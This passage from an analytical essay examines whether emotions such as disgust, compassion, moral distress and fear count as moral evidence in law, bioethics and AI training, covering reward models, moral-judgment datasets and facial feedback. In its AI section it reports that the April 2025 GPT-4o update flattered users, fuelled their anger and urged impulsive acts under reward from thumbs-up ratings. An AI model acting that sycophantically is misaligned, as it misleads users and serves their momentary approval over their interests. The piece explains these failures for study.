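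Maroney is right that the experiments don't show that such feelings make judges worse. Judges sometimes need to understand a feeling to apply the law properly. Bandes describes *Safford v. Redding* (2009), in which school officials had strip-searched a thirteen-year-old girl. Whether the search was reasonable depended partly on how degrading it was, and some of the justices compared it with boys changing in a locker room. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only woman on the Court at the time, explained why it was much worse, and briefs from psychologists and social workers supported her. The Court ruled that the search was unconstitutional.

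But Maroney's reply doesn't excuse the judges in the visa experiment, and she doesn't claim that it does. A judge could think about the father for a month and come to feel a deep and entirely appropriate compassion for him. That compassion would still be an improper basis for deciding whether the passport was forged, because his daughter's illness has no bearing on that question.

Wistrich and colleagues recommend that judges imagine the same case with the opposite kind of person. A judge who feels sorry for the student in the strip-search case should ask how she would rule if the robber had brought it. They don't recommend trying to suppress the feeling, which takes effort and may not work. They also suggest that courts could assign two judges to a case, so that the one who decides it never sees the inflammatory evidence the other has excluded.

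Imagining a different person works well in the visa case because nothing about the father should matter to the ruling. It would help much less in Maroney's fraud case, where the addiction, the children and the widow's lost home are all relevant to the sentence. The judge can't test her feelings by swapping those facts for others, so she has to decide how much each one should count.

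## How bioethics weighs disgust, distress and fear

When British scientists announced in early 1997 that they had cloned a sheep named Dolly, bioethicists had much less to work from than a judge, who usually has a statute or an earlier case. Polls showed overwhelming opposition to cloning people, and President Clinton gave a national commission ninety days to report on the ethics of it. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who testified against cloning, thought the public's revulsion was itself a reason for a ban.

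### The argument from repugnance

Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, expanded a magazine essay he had published the year before. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. People of all kinds, believers and atheists, scientists and humanists, find human cloning repugnant.
2. In some important cases, repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that nobody can fully put into arguments.
3. Cloning is one of these cases. It repels people because it violates things they rightly hold dear, and not because it is new.
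4. Widespread revulsion is therefore prima facie evidence of a violation, and anyone who calls it timidity or superstition has to prove it.

Kass admits that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thinks some horrors need no argument. He asks whether anyone can fully justify the horror of incest between a father and his adult daughter, of eating human flesh, or even of murder. He thinks people who can't are not wrong to be horrified, and he distrusts anyone who explains the horror of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding.

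Kass has a point about murder, since most people are more certain that it is wrong than they are of any theory of why. But murder has a victim, and anyone can say what the murderer did to him. For his cloning argument, Kass needs a case in which people can't say what is wrong but are still right that something is. In his third premise he asserts that cloning is such a case, which is what his opponents deny.

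Kass also raises objections that don't depend on repugnance, so a person who feels no disgust can assess them. His safety objection is strong. The Scottish team transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb, so trying the technique on people would be a reckless experiment on the resulting children. He also argues that a cloned child would grow up in constant comparison with someone who had already lived with the same genes, and that the child's parents might see the child more as a product than a gift.

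### How many people feel it

Kass's first premise is a factual claim. May (2016) tested it in *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning* by surveying 226 American adults recruited online. They read a short description of cloning and wrote down any emotions that came to mind. Only 26 (11.5%) mentioned disgust or anything like it. When May gave them lists of emotions, 31% chose disgust or repugnance, 45% chose anxiety, and 68% chose interest or curiosity. Of the 107 who thought cloning was immoral, 59% chose disgust from the lists, but only 24% had mentioned it unprompted.

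These figures may even be too high, because some people say "disgusting" when they only mean "very wrong". Kass could answer that May asked too late. Kass complained in the 1990s that films and jokes had already made people more comfortable with the idea of cloning. May replies that this abandons the argument, which was supposed to rest on a revulsion that people actually feel. The earlier, more horrified public may have seen the matter more clearly, but Kass would need some other reason to think so, since the strength of their revulsion can't show that it was accurate.

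### When revulsion has been wrong

*Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett, 2016) points out that conservatives no longer feel some of the revulsion their predecessors felt. In 1912, Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that it was "little short of nauseating and disgusting" for women to use force in their campaign for the vote. Widely shared repugnance isn't much better evidence, since majorities once felt it at interracial marriage. Kass is also disgusted by people who lick ice cream in public, a reaction few others would ask the law to take seriously.

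Devolder, Yip and Douglas (2019) similarly object in *The Ethics of Creating and Using Human-Animal Chimeras* that people's intuitive reactions differ, and that anyone who accepts their own reactions without asking for a rational basis may have no grounds for rejecting the intuitions of people who condone racism or slavery.

This doesn't show that disgust is always mistaken, just as arguments for slavery don't show that all arguments are worthless. But an opponent can attack the premises of an argument for slavery. If a man says only that interracial marriage revolts him, and that his revulsion is wiser than anything he can put into words, he gives his opponent nothing to attack. Kass accepts that reason may overrule repugnance in some cases, such as repugnance at cutting into a body for surgery. McConnell and Kennett reply that he never explains how to tell those cases from cloning.

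Empathy is easier to check than disgust. Eckl and Deininger (2024), in *A Tempered Rationalism for a Tempered Yuck Factor*, observe that empathy has plainly gone wrong if it misrepresents what the other person feels. If the chaplain on the hospital committee believes he is sharing the transplant patient's terror, but the patient is bored, the chaplain is mistaken and can find this out by asking. Disgust has no obvious test of this kind. It can misfire about food, as when someone gags on a drink he wrongly believes has gone off, but it is much less clear what the nurse would have to learn about the pig kidney to show that her disgust had misfired.

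### Repugnance as a performance error

May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, raises a different objection, that disgust may have too little to do with moral judgment to count as moral wisdom. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a person understands, and performance, which is how she uses that understanding on a given occasion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. Their answer is a performance error because it comes from inattention rather than mistaken beliefs about the Bible.

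May thinks disgust affects moral judgment much as inattention or fatigue does. A factor that is part of people's normal moral understanding should make a large difference to their verdicts. In an experiment by Fiery Cushman, people judged a welder who might burn her partner's hand. The average judgment of wrongness moved from near one end of the scale to near the other depending on whether she meant to burn him. Disgust, by contrast, makes people at most slightly harsher about acts they already condemn, and reading about the act in print that is hard to read has the same effect.

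But the disgust in these experiments was mostly incidental, whereas Kass is talking about disgust at cloning itself. To apply the experiments to his argument, May needs the further claim that disgust at a practice usually follows from a moral judgment, and the evidence for that is thinner. May also accepts that people can be justified in a moral belief they can't explain. So if May is right, the nurse may still know something she can't put into words, but she doesn't know it through her disgust.

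### Trained and untrained feelings

McConnell and Kennett agree, up to a point, that we might still trust the revulsion of somebody with long experience. They explain why with an idea from the philosopher Karen Jones. A shark's instincts usually lead it to food, but it will keep taking baited hooks because, unlike a person, it can't ask whether its instincts still suit its surroundings. A trainee surgeon feels disgust at blood and entrails, which is useful for avoiding disease but not for operating. She deliberately sets the disgust aside, and eventually she stops feeling it. McConnell and Kennett conclude that the authority of intuitions is "parasitic on long-term reflective training".

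It follows that nobody has a trained feeling about a really new technology. Disgust can be a reason to proceed with caution, but McConnell and Kennett don't think it is enough to end the discussion. The transplant surgeon's enthusiasm shouldn't end it either, because it is as untrained as the nurse's disgust.

A feeling can fade through habit alone, so its loss doesn't prove training. A surgeon whose disgust fades while she watches her patients recover has some evidence that she was right to ignore it. But a researcher who does something cruel to animals every day will probably stop minding too. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov: "man gets used to everything—the beast!"

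### A tempered yuck factor

In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), the philosopher Mary Midgley argued that people shouldn't dismiss revulsion at the outset as "mere feeling", because there are sometimes legitimate objections behind it. With time, people can spell out these objections, weigh them, and endorse or dismiss them.

Eckl and Deininger turn this into a more explicit position. They take strict rationalism to claim that people have a faculty of reason that works independently of emotion, and that moral judgments need a justification any competent person could examine. They reject the first claim, because thinking and feeling seem too closely connected, but keep the second. On their reading, Kass gives up the need for such a justification, because if someone still doesn't share his revulsion after he has tried to arouse it, he has to conclude that she can't see what he sees.

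Their main example is the Belgian Blue, a breed of cattle so heavily muscled that many people find it revolting. On their view, revulsion is a good reason to start asking questions, even for someone who can't yet say what is wrong. She should ask where the feeling comes from. Midgley warned that disgust can come from unfamiliarity or a chance association, as with a horror of cats, and a feeling with such an origin should carry little weight.

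If the feeling persists, she has to work out what she is objecting to. Bulging veins may be part of what revolts her, but they are no reason to condemn the breeder. She may also be reacting to signs that the animal can't live normally, and the facts support that concern. Vets deliver more than 90% of the calves by caesarean section, and some calves have tongues so large that they struggle to suckle. A farmer who thinks Belgian Blues are handsome can check these facts and see why they matter.

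So disgust can be a legitimate reason to start an inquiry, but it isn't enough to settle one. Before disgust can support a recommendation, someone has to state an objection that people who don't feel it can understand, show that the facts support the objection, and weigh it against opposing considerations. People who feel no disgust are still qualified to join the discussion, although Kass seems to disagree.

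This is sensible advice, though many rationalists could follow it too. Eckl and Deininger admit that a rationalist can treat disgust as a sign that something may be wrong and then look for the reasons. They disagree with the rationalist mainly because they think the search for reasons also depends on feeling. For example, a woman trying to find out why cats horrify her will probably have to recall the horror. Their view is less helpful if the nurse has thought hard, found no objection that holds up, and is still disgusted.

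### Chimeras

A chimera is an organism with cells from more than one genetic source. Scientists hope to grow human kidneys inside pigs by altering a pig embryo so that it can't form its own kidneys, then injecting human stem cells that would form them instead. Suppose the hospital committee receives a proposal for this research, and the nurse finds it even more disgusting than the transplant.

Someone who feels disgust at an experiment may simply be reacting to something strange. *Ethical aspects of creating human–nonhuman chimeras capable of human gamete production* treats such reactions as an "early warning system". In the case of animals that could produce human eggs or sperm, it attributes most of these reactions to the mixing of categories that people usually keep apart. A person can notice this "strange smell" without thinking the research is immoral.

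If the nurse thinks there is more to it, she can draw on the main objections in the literature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* lists. They include that chimeras are unnatural, that they will cause moral confusion, and that trapping human capacities in an animal's body is an affront to human dignity. The appeal to nature is weak on its own, since natural things such as cancer can be bad and unnatural things such as kidney transplants can be good.

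The argument from moral confusion makes a prediction. Jason Scott Robert and Françoise Baylis argued that creatures neither clearly human nor clearly animal would cause "inexorable moral confusion" and threaten social practices that depend on the difference. Devolder, Rottman and colleagues (2025), in *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?*, looked for signs of this. They asked 499 American adults about transplanting animal hearts and kidneys into people:

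| Question | Scale | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right or wrong? | −3 (very wrong) to 3 (very right) | 0.85 |
| Does it make you feel nauseated? | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | 2.88 |
| Does it blur the distinction between animals and humans? | 1 to 7 | 2.94 |
| Does it make the recipient less morally valuable? | 1 to 7 | 1.85 |

In a second study, 182 British adults compared chimeras with ordinary pigs and ordinary people on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that the two mattered equally. A person with a pig's heart scored 4.06, which is essentially the same as 4. A pig with a human heart scored 4.25, and a pig with human brain cells scored 4.66.

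These people seem clear that a man with a pig's kidney is a man, and that a pig with a human heart is a pig that matters perhaps a little more than other pigs. But they were answering online questions about brief descriptions, and might feel differently in front of a real animal. A minority also do feel sick at the idea, which can't be seen from the averages. Still, the averages are hard to reconcile with a claim that revulsion at these transplants is widespread, and they give the committee little reason to reject the proposal because of moral confusion.

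The slightly higher score for pigs with human brain cells points to a better objection. If human cells spread to the pig's brain, the animal might become capable of suffering in ways that pigs normally can't. Researchers can investigate this welfare question. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, a 2026 systematic review, recommends that ethics committees question whether chimera research is scientifically necessary and require a detailed plan for monitoring how many human cells the animals take up. It also recommends telling people who donate cells that researchers may use them to make chimeras, a possibility that consent forms rarely mention.

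The committee could therefore approve the study on condition that the researchers check the brains of the first fetuses for human cells and stop if they find more than an agreed amount. The review doesn't specify that amount. If the nurse is still disgusted when the researchers have met every condition, the committee couldn't refuse the study for that reason under Eckl and Deininger's standard. It could still begin with a small study and ask her again when the results come in.

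### Clinicians' moral distress

Hospital staff also have feelings about things they are already doing. Suppose a nurse goes home and cries because she has to draw blood every few hours from a dying man. The tests hurt him and won't change his treatment, but they continue because the consultant hasn't yet told the man's family that he is dying.

In his 1984 textbook *Nursing Practice*, the philosopher Andrew Jameton defined moral distress as what happens when someone knows the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to do it. If a nurse knows that a patient's tests should stop, her distress is a sign that continuing them is wrong. But the definition assumes that she knows this, and a nurse who is mistaken feels the same distress. Megan-Jane Johnstone and Alison Hutchinson made this objection in 2015, when they criticised research on moral distress for assuming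 that nurses' moral judgments were correct.

More recent definitions of moral distress usually don't require a person to know what is right. In 2016, Stephen Campbell, Connie Ulrich and Christine Grady proposed one that also covers people who are unsure what is right, and people who did the best thing available in a bad situation and still feel terrible. Georgina Morley and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2019 and required only a moral event, psychological distress, and a causal link between them. These definitions fit clinicians' experience better, but they also make distress weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a nurse can have moral distress after doing what she should have done.

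Questionnaires have a similar limit. A widely used one lists 27 situations, and staff rate how often each one happens and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. Multiplying the two ratings for each situation and adding up the results gives a total of up to 432. A ward with a very high total probably has a serious problem, but you can't tell from it whether the staff are right about any particular patient.

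Sometimes the distress comes from a disagreement. *Spanning our differences* (Antiel, Humeniuk and Tilburt, 2014) reports a survey that 1,032 American physicians completed. About a third had no moral objection to helping a terminally ill patient hasten her death, about a third had a moderate objection, and the rest objected strongly. The strong objectors and those with no objection differed most in the weight they gave to sanctity and degradation, by 1.2 points on a six-point scale. If a hospital in a state that allows assisted dying turns such a patient away, the refusal may distress one of its doctors, while agreeing would have distressed another just as much. Their distress shows that the hospital has a disagreement to deal with, but not which doctor is right.

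Exhaustion is easier to recognise in principle. If the nurse is as upset about the parking as about the blood tests, and feels better about both after a week off, she was probably worn out. If she comes back rested and the tests still trouble her, and a colleague from another ward reacts the same way to the chart, somebody should speak to the consultant. But if she is worn out because the hospital won't hire enough staff, she may be right that it is treating her and her patients badly, even if she is wrong about the blood tests.

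Her distress also matters for a reason that doesn't depend on whether she is right. She is deciding how to treat the patient, but the hospital's decisions also affect her, so it owes her some help even if the tests turn out to be necessary.

### Fear, depression and the capacity to decide

A patient's feelings also raise the question of whether he is able to make the decision at all. Doctors commonly follow a framework that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in 1988, which requires a patient to be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to him, and reason about it. In 1998, the philosopher Louis Charland argued that the framework should also include emotion, because someone who feels nothing at the prospect of losing his leg may not fully appreciate what the surgeon is telling him.

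Fear can be a reason for a patient's decision, but it can also leave the patient unable to make one. In 1997, the English Court of Appeal held that panic had temporarily deprived a pregnant woman, known as MB, of the capacity to decide. She had agreed to a caesarean section but kept refusing the anaesthetic because she was terrified of needles. The judges also said that fear of an operation may be a rational reason for refusing it. Capacity therefore depends on whether a patient can still use what she knows to make a decision, however frightened she is.

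The man who has been offered the pig kidney has good reason to be afraid. Devolder and colleagues mention two patients who received such kidneys in 2024. One lived for two months, and the other lost the kidney after 47 days and died two months later. Later recipients have kept theirs longer, but the operation is still experimental. If he says he is afraid of spending his last months in a hospital bed and would prefer to stay on dialysis, his fear reflects something he values, and the surgeon should accept his refusal. If he wants the kidney but can't follow a sentence about it without panicking, he may not be able to decide that day. The staff should try again when he is calmer, perhaps with a relative in the room, before anyone considers deciding for him.

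Depression is harder to assess, because a depressed patient can be calm and well informed. The bioethicist Carl Elliott argued in 1997 that some severely depressed people understand the risks of a medical study but don't care what happens to them, which tests of understanding would miss. In a large American study in the 1990s, Grisso and Appelbaum found that about a quarter of patients in hospital with depression did poorly on at least one measure of decision-making ability, compared with about half of those with schizophrenia. So doctors can't assume that a depressed patient lacks capacity. But the measures weren't designed to detect whether patients cared about the outcome, so some of the other three quarters may have had the problem Elliott describes.

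One way to find out whether a preference comes from depression is to treat the depression and ask again. In 1994, Linda Ganzini and colleagues asked depressed elderly patients in hospital which life-sustaining treatments they would want, then asked again after treating their depression. Most of those who recovered gave similar answers both times. Those whose answers changed tended to have been the most severely depressed and hopeless, and they wanted more life-sustaining treatment after recovering. This suggests doctors should postpone irreversible decisions for very hopeless patients where they can, and usually accept the preferences of other depressed patients.

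This method depends on the patient recovering, and on her having values that the illness has hidden rather than replaced. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia who understood that they might die but said that being thin mattered more to them than living. Some felt that the illness was part of who they were. Tan's team suggested that such values might be pathological and might undermine a patient's capacity even when her reasoning is faultless. This may be true of a girl who had different priorities a year earlier. But the idea is dangerous, because a doctor who dislikes a patient's decision can call almost any value behind it pathological.

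### Examining feelings together

Bert Molewijk and colleagues in the Netherlands have developed a procedure for talking about such feelings, called moral case deliberation. A trained facilitator meets with a group of staff to discuss a real case from their work. Someone describes what happened, and the group agrees on the moral question. They try to imagine themselves in the position of each person involved, list what each one values, and look for alternatives. Each participant then says what they would do and why, and the group compares the answers.

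In two papers from 2011, Molewijk and colleagues argued that participants should examine their emotions during this process rather than set them aside. They followed Aristotle, who thought that a person's anger can have the right or wrong target and be the right or wrong strength. If the nurse who drew the dying man's blood says she is furious with the consultant, the facilitator asks what she thinks he did wrong. She may answer that he is a coward, and a colleague may point out that he has tried to call the family twice and they haven't called back. She may then be less angry with him but still object to the blood tests.

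A group can correct a feeling in this way only if people admit to it. The nurse might say nothing if the consultant is sitting opposite her, and the group might then mistake her silence for agreement. People who work together also tend to share feelings, so team members can end up confirming one another's irritation with a difficult patient.

The evidence that moral case deliberation works is encouraging but weak. Maaike Haan and colleagues reviewed the research in 2018 and found reports of changes in individuals and in how colleagues worked together, but little about changes in the organisations. Much of this evidence came from participants' own accounts. Participants can reliably say whether they felt supported, but they can't easily tell whether the meeting improved their decisions.

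### Screening public attitudes

Moral case deliberation suits a hospital ward, but not a government deciding whether to allow chimera research. For such policy questions, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed collective reflective equilibrium in practice in 2021. It adapts Rawls's idea that people should adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Policymakers start with data on public attitudes. They screen out attitudes that rest on prejudice or factual mistakes, then compare the rest with the main ethical theories to find a policy that fits both. Public attitudes count for more where reasonable people disagree than where there is already an ethical consensus.

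Savulescu and colleagues illustrated the method with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Most preferred to save more lives, which many ethical theories support. They also tended to spare executives over homeless people, a preference policymakers should reject however many people share it. The preference for saving the young over the old is harder to judge because some theories support it and others don't, so public opinion could make a difference there.

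Under this procedure, revulsion at cloning would carry some weight, but policymakers would first have to find out how many people felt it, whether those people understood what cloning was, and whether any plausible ethical theory supported them. Kass wanted the revulsion to put the burden of proof on cloning's defenders, which this procedure wouldn't allow.

The screening is the weak point because a panel of bioethicists could easily dismiss the attitudes it dislikes as prejudices, keep the ones it shares as insights, and then report that the public agrees with it. Using several ethical theories makes this harder, but people accept or reject theories partly because of how they feel about cases. The driverless car example shows how the method is supposed to work, but it doesn't test whether different people would get the same results. Someone could test that by giving the same survey responses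 to two panels with different politics and comparing the attitudes they threw out.

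## How human feelings enter an AI system's learned values

Officials who screen public attitudes can ask people why they hold them, but AI developers mostly work with records that no longer include people's reasons. Human feelings can reach a language model through the text it first learns from, collections of moral judgments, raters' comparisons of its answers, and its users' ratings. Researchers have also trained software on people's facial expressions.

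### Text from the web

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model can pick up moral attitudes from this text without anyone marking it as right or wrong. If people usually sound furious when they write about landlords who keep deposits, a model has to connect such landlords with fury to predict those sentences well.

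An angry post records more than a vote or a click does. A tenant who writes that she feels cheated usually also says what her landlord did. But her post doesn't show whether she was short of sleep, whether she exaggerated, or whether she regretted posting a week later. Tenants who weren't angry enough to write don't appear in the data at all. Someone who sees only the angry posts can't tell how often harmless acts provoke them, and without that rate, an angry post is hard to use as evidence of harm.

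Pretraining alone used to produce unreliable moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The model once rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as "good". Without examples in the prompt, it agreed with the human label on 68% of simple moral statements, where guessing would score 50%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that such models learn only minimal moral knowledge from their default training. But adding 30 examples to the prompt raised the score to 82%. Thirty examples are too few to teach much morality, so GPT-3 had probably learned a good deal already, and the examples mainly showed it what sort of answer the researchers wanted. Models have improved so much since then that GPT-3's particular mistakes are mostly of historical interest.

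### Collections of moral judgments

Some researchers have gathered moral judgments deliberately. For Social-Chem-101, published in 2020, Maxwell Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 everyday situations from the advice column Dear Abby, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums. On one of the forums, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then wrote about 292,000 "rules of thumb" for these situations. Each rule joins a judgment to an action, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. The workers also labelled rules on twelve dimensions, such as how much cultural pressure people are under to follow them.

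Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a test of whether a model can predict widespread moral judgments about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and common sense. It has more than 130,000 scenarios, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Crowdworkers supplied the short common-sense scenarios, and the long ones came from the Reddit forum about quarrels. The researchers chose common-sense cases that don't divide people, leaving out subjects like mercy killing and capital punishment. This removes a lot of noise, but also most of the cases, such as the pig kidney, in which anyone would need to know whether a feeling is evidence. It also doesn't filter out prejudices that all the raters share.

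Jiang and colleagues combined Social-Chem-101, the short ETHICS scenarios and three other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments, and trained a model called Delphi on it. Delphi outputs "It's good" for "helping a friend" and "It's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". It matched the human judgment on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen.

The collection has 1.7 million entries but fewer independent judgments. About 87% of the entries derive from Social-Chem-101, and most of these are rewordings. The researchers turned each action into a question, added the situation it came from, and used software to produce a false version of each rule ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others"). One worker's verdict could therefore appear about six times, and if a foul mood affected that verdict, the effect would be repeated too.

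It is also hard to find out who the workers were. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) explains that the public version of Social-Chem-101 contains no demographic information, so the researchers had to ask its creators for the workers' gender, age and income. The study used 400 rules, each labelled by 50 workers, so disagreement is at least visible. Jiang and colleagues report the annotators' demographics where available, but when they describe where the labels came from, they don't mention anyone asking the workers how they felt while judging. They write that the Norm Bank inherits the workers' judgments "as is".

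The parties' feelings do appear in the data. In one entry, Mike fails a big test, feels frustrated and goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags, which a worker labelled as fine. Delphi can learn from such entries that a person's frustration may change how others should see his conduct. But the data doesn't record whether the worker was frustrated too. And when a story comes from the Reddit forum, the narrator usually has a stake in the verdict, so the worker labelling it may feel what the narrator wanted her to feel.

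Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951. He wanted to collect many people's moral judgments and look for shared patterns, which would reduce the influence of any one person's quirks. But a developer can't limit a dataset to what Rawls called considered judgments if the dataset doesn't record whether the people making them were upset. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers have shared prejudices, and they included a dataset of offensive posts to counter racism and sexism. They chose it because they already had a view about which attitudes were prejudices, as Savulescu's policymakers would need to have.

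### What is known about raters' moods

Direct evidence on how much raters' moods change their moral labels is hard to find. The closest work is about labelling emotions. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) reports that the amount of context raters get when labelling emotion in speech changes both their labels and the performance of software trained on them. According to *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), the order of the samples also affects the labels, and high agreement between raters may just mean that the raters are alike. What a rater has just heard can therefore affect her labels, but neither finding shows that her mood was the reason.

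Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, studied mood and fatigue directly, but with simulated workers. Her software chose who should label each item based on past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and this reduced mistakes. However, she had to build the effects of mood and fatigue into the simulation, using earlier research on human performance. For example, fatigue made workers 2% worse in one version and 4% worse in another. The simulation shows that tracking mood and fatigue would help if they matter this much, but not whether they do. Her tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, also have correct answers, so she could count the errors, which nobody can do with a verdict on Mike.

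Landy and Goodwin's review gives some reason to expect small effects from unrelated disgust.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Developers often ask raters for comparisons because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either a score. They then fit the reward model to these choices with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, then:

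P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that raters choose A is the logistic function of A's reward minus the other response's reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it gets closer to 1 the more A's reward exceeds the other. During training, the developer's software adjusts the rewards until the formula makes the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

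In an invented example, a man writes that his brother forgot his birthday and asks whether he should stop speaking to him. Answer A suggests phoning the brother first. Answer B tells the man that he deserves better and has every right to walk away. Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B on considered value, meaning what raters would think after calm reflection. Raters should then choose A 73% of the time. But B is warm and takes the man's side, and the raters have just read his unhappy message. If this emotional appeal adds 1.6 points to B, B leads by 0.6 and raters choose A only 35% of the time. The software correctly infers B's 0.6-point lead from these choices and ranks B first.

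A developer who is worried about the result might hire more raters:

| Raters | Share choosing A, with typical chance error | Fitted lead of A over B, with typical chance error | Distance from the considered lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35% ± 10 points | −0.6 ± 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 35% ± 1 point | −0.6 ± 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 250,000 | 35% ± 0.1 points | −0.6 ± 0.004 | 1.6 |

Adding raters shrinks the random noise, but the error stays at 1.6. With 25 raters, A still has a 7% chance of winning a majority by luck. With 2,500, it has practically none, so the extra raters the developer paid for make the wrong ranking nearly certain.

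Feelings that differ from rater to rater distort the result less. Suppose instead that half the raters are in a mood that adds 1.6 to B, and the other half are in one that adds 1.6 to A. The first group chooses A 35% of the time and the second 93%, for an average of 64%. A still comes first, but its fitted lead is about 0.6, which is smaller than it should be.

The recorded choices don't show whether the 1.6 was a mistake, because the numbers would be the same either way. Perhaps answer A was cold, and the raters noticed that it would hurt a lonely man. Some of B's advantage would then belong in its considered value, and a developer who removed the whole advantage would discard moral evidence.

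If raters keep choosing warm, partisan answers, the reward model will tend to score warmth and partisanship highly in other answers too, and the AI system will learn to produce more of both.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a roughly similar problem in April 2025, with ratings from users instead of paid raters. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

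OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the balance between them affects how the models behave. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and in an early assessment OpenAI said it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data was one of several changes that had looked good separately, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much each contributed, so the problem can't be attributed to the thumbs data alone.

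A thumbs-up for working code and a thumbs-up for "you were right to shout at her" are recorded the same way. In the second case, the user is a party to the quarrel, and the woman he shouted at can't rate the advice. His pleasure is a real benefit to him, and a company may reasonably care about it, but it is poor evidence that the advice was good. He also rates the advice too soon to know whether it helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

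Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They couldn't point to a failed test, and OpenAI didn't use any test for sycophancy in its launch decisions. The formal evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

Here, the users enjoyed the model but the testers felt uneasy about it. The testers were like an experienced nurse who senses that something is wrong with a patient but can't say what. Their unease drew on a lot of time spent with earlier models, while the users' enjoyment was partly the problem itself. One case doesn't show that testers' hunches are usually right. But OpenAI had turned the users' feelings into numbers, and it gave those numbers more weight than the testers' remarks.

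### Faces as feedback

People who give feedback by pressing a button do so deliberately. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to use reactions that people don't intend as feedback, such as scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to teach a machine with their expressions, but Cui and colleagues told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

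Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. Software extracted facial movements and head nods and shakes from videos of the participants, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict from these which of the three events had just happened.

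The faces contained some information, though not much. Six of the researchers first tried to rank the three events from best to worst by watching the faces, without being shown what the events meant. Five did better than chance, but only one clearly did. The trained network also beat chance on recordings it hadn't seen. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi updated its estimates of the rewards from their faces as it drove, and in nine sessions it earned more than a taxi driving at random. The network also transferred to a different task, scoring viewers' reactions to a robot arm sorting rubbish. Its ranking of eight clips agreed fairly well with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect).

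The main thing a camera misses is what a feeling is about. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that people may react late or in anticipation. Their participants sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch, but in a kitchen, a scowl might be about the robot, the radio or a phone call.

Moral questions raise a further difficulty. The network could learn what a smile meant because the researchers knew how many points the taxi had just won or lost, but nobody has a similar score for whether a pig kidney transplant is right. The viewers' pay also depended on the points, so their faces mainly showed what was good for them. Some of them would probably have smiled if the taxi had earned 6 points by cheating a passenger.

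One attraction of involuntary reactions is that people can't easily disguise them. A nurse who keeps quiet because a consultant is sitting opposite her may still wince. But because she can't easily control the wince, using it would also be troubling. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people's reactions to political messages without consent and use them to make the messages more persuasive. They add that people who know a machine is watching may put on expressions to manipulate it.

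### Values and errors in the same behaviour

Even a developer who knew how people would behave in every possible situation couldn't tell from their behaviour alone which choices express their values and which are emotional slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One model of a person has two components. The reward function R represents what she values, and the planner p is everything that turns her values into behaviour, including her biases, moods and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. But for any reward function, some planner fits π, for example one that ignores R and always outputs π.

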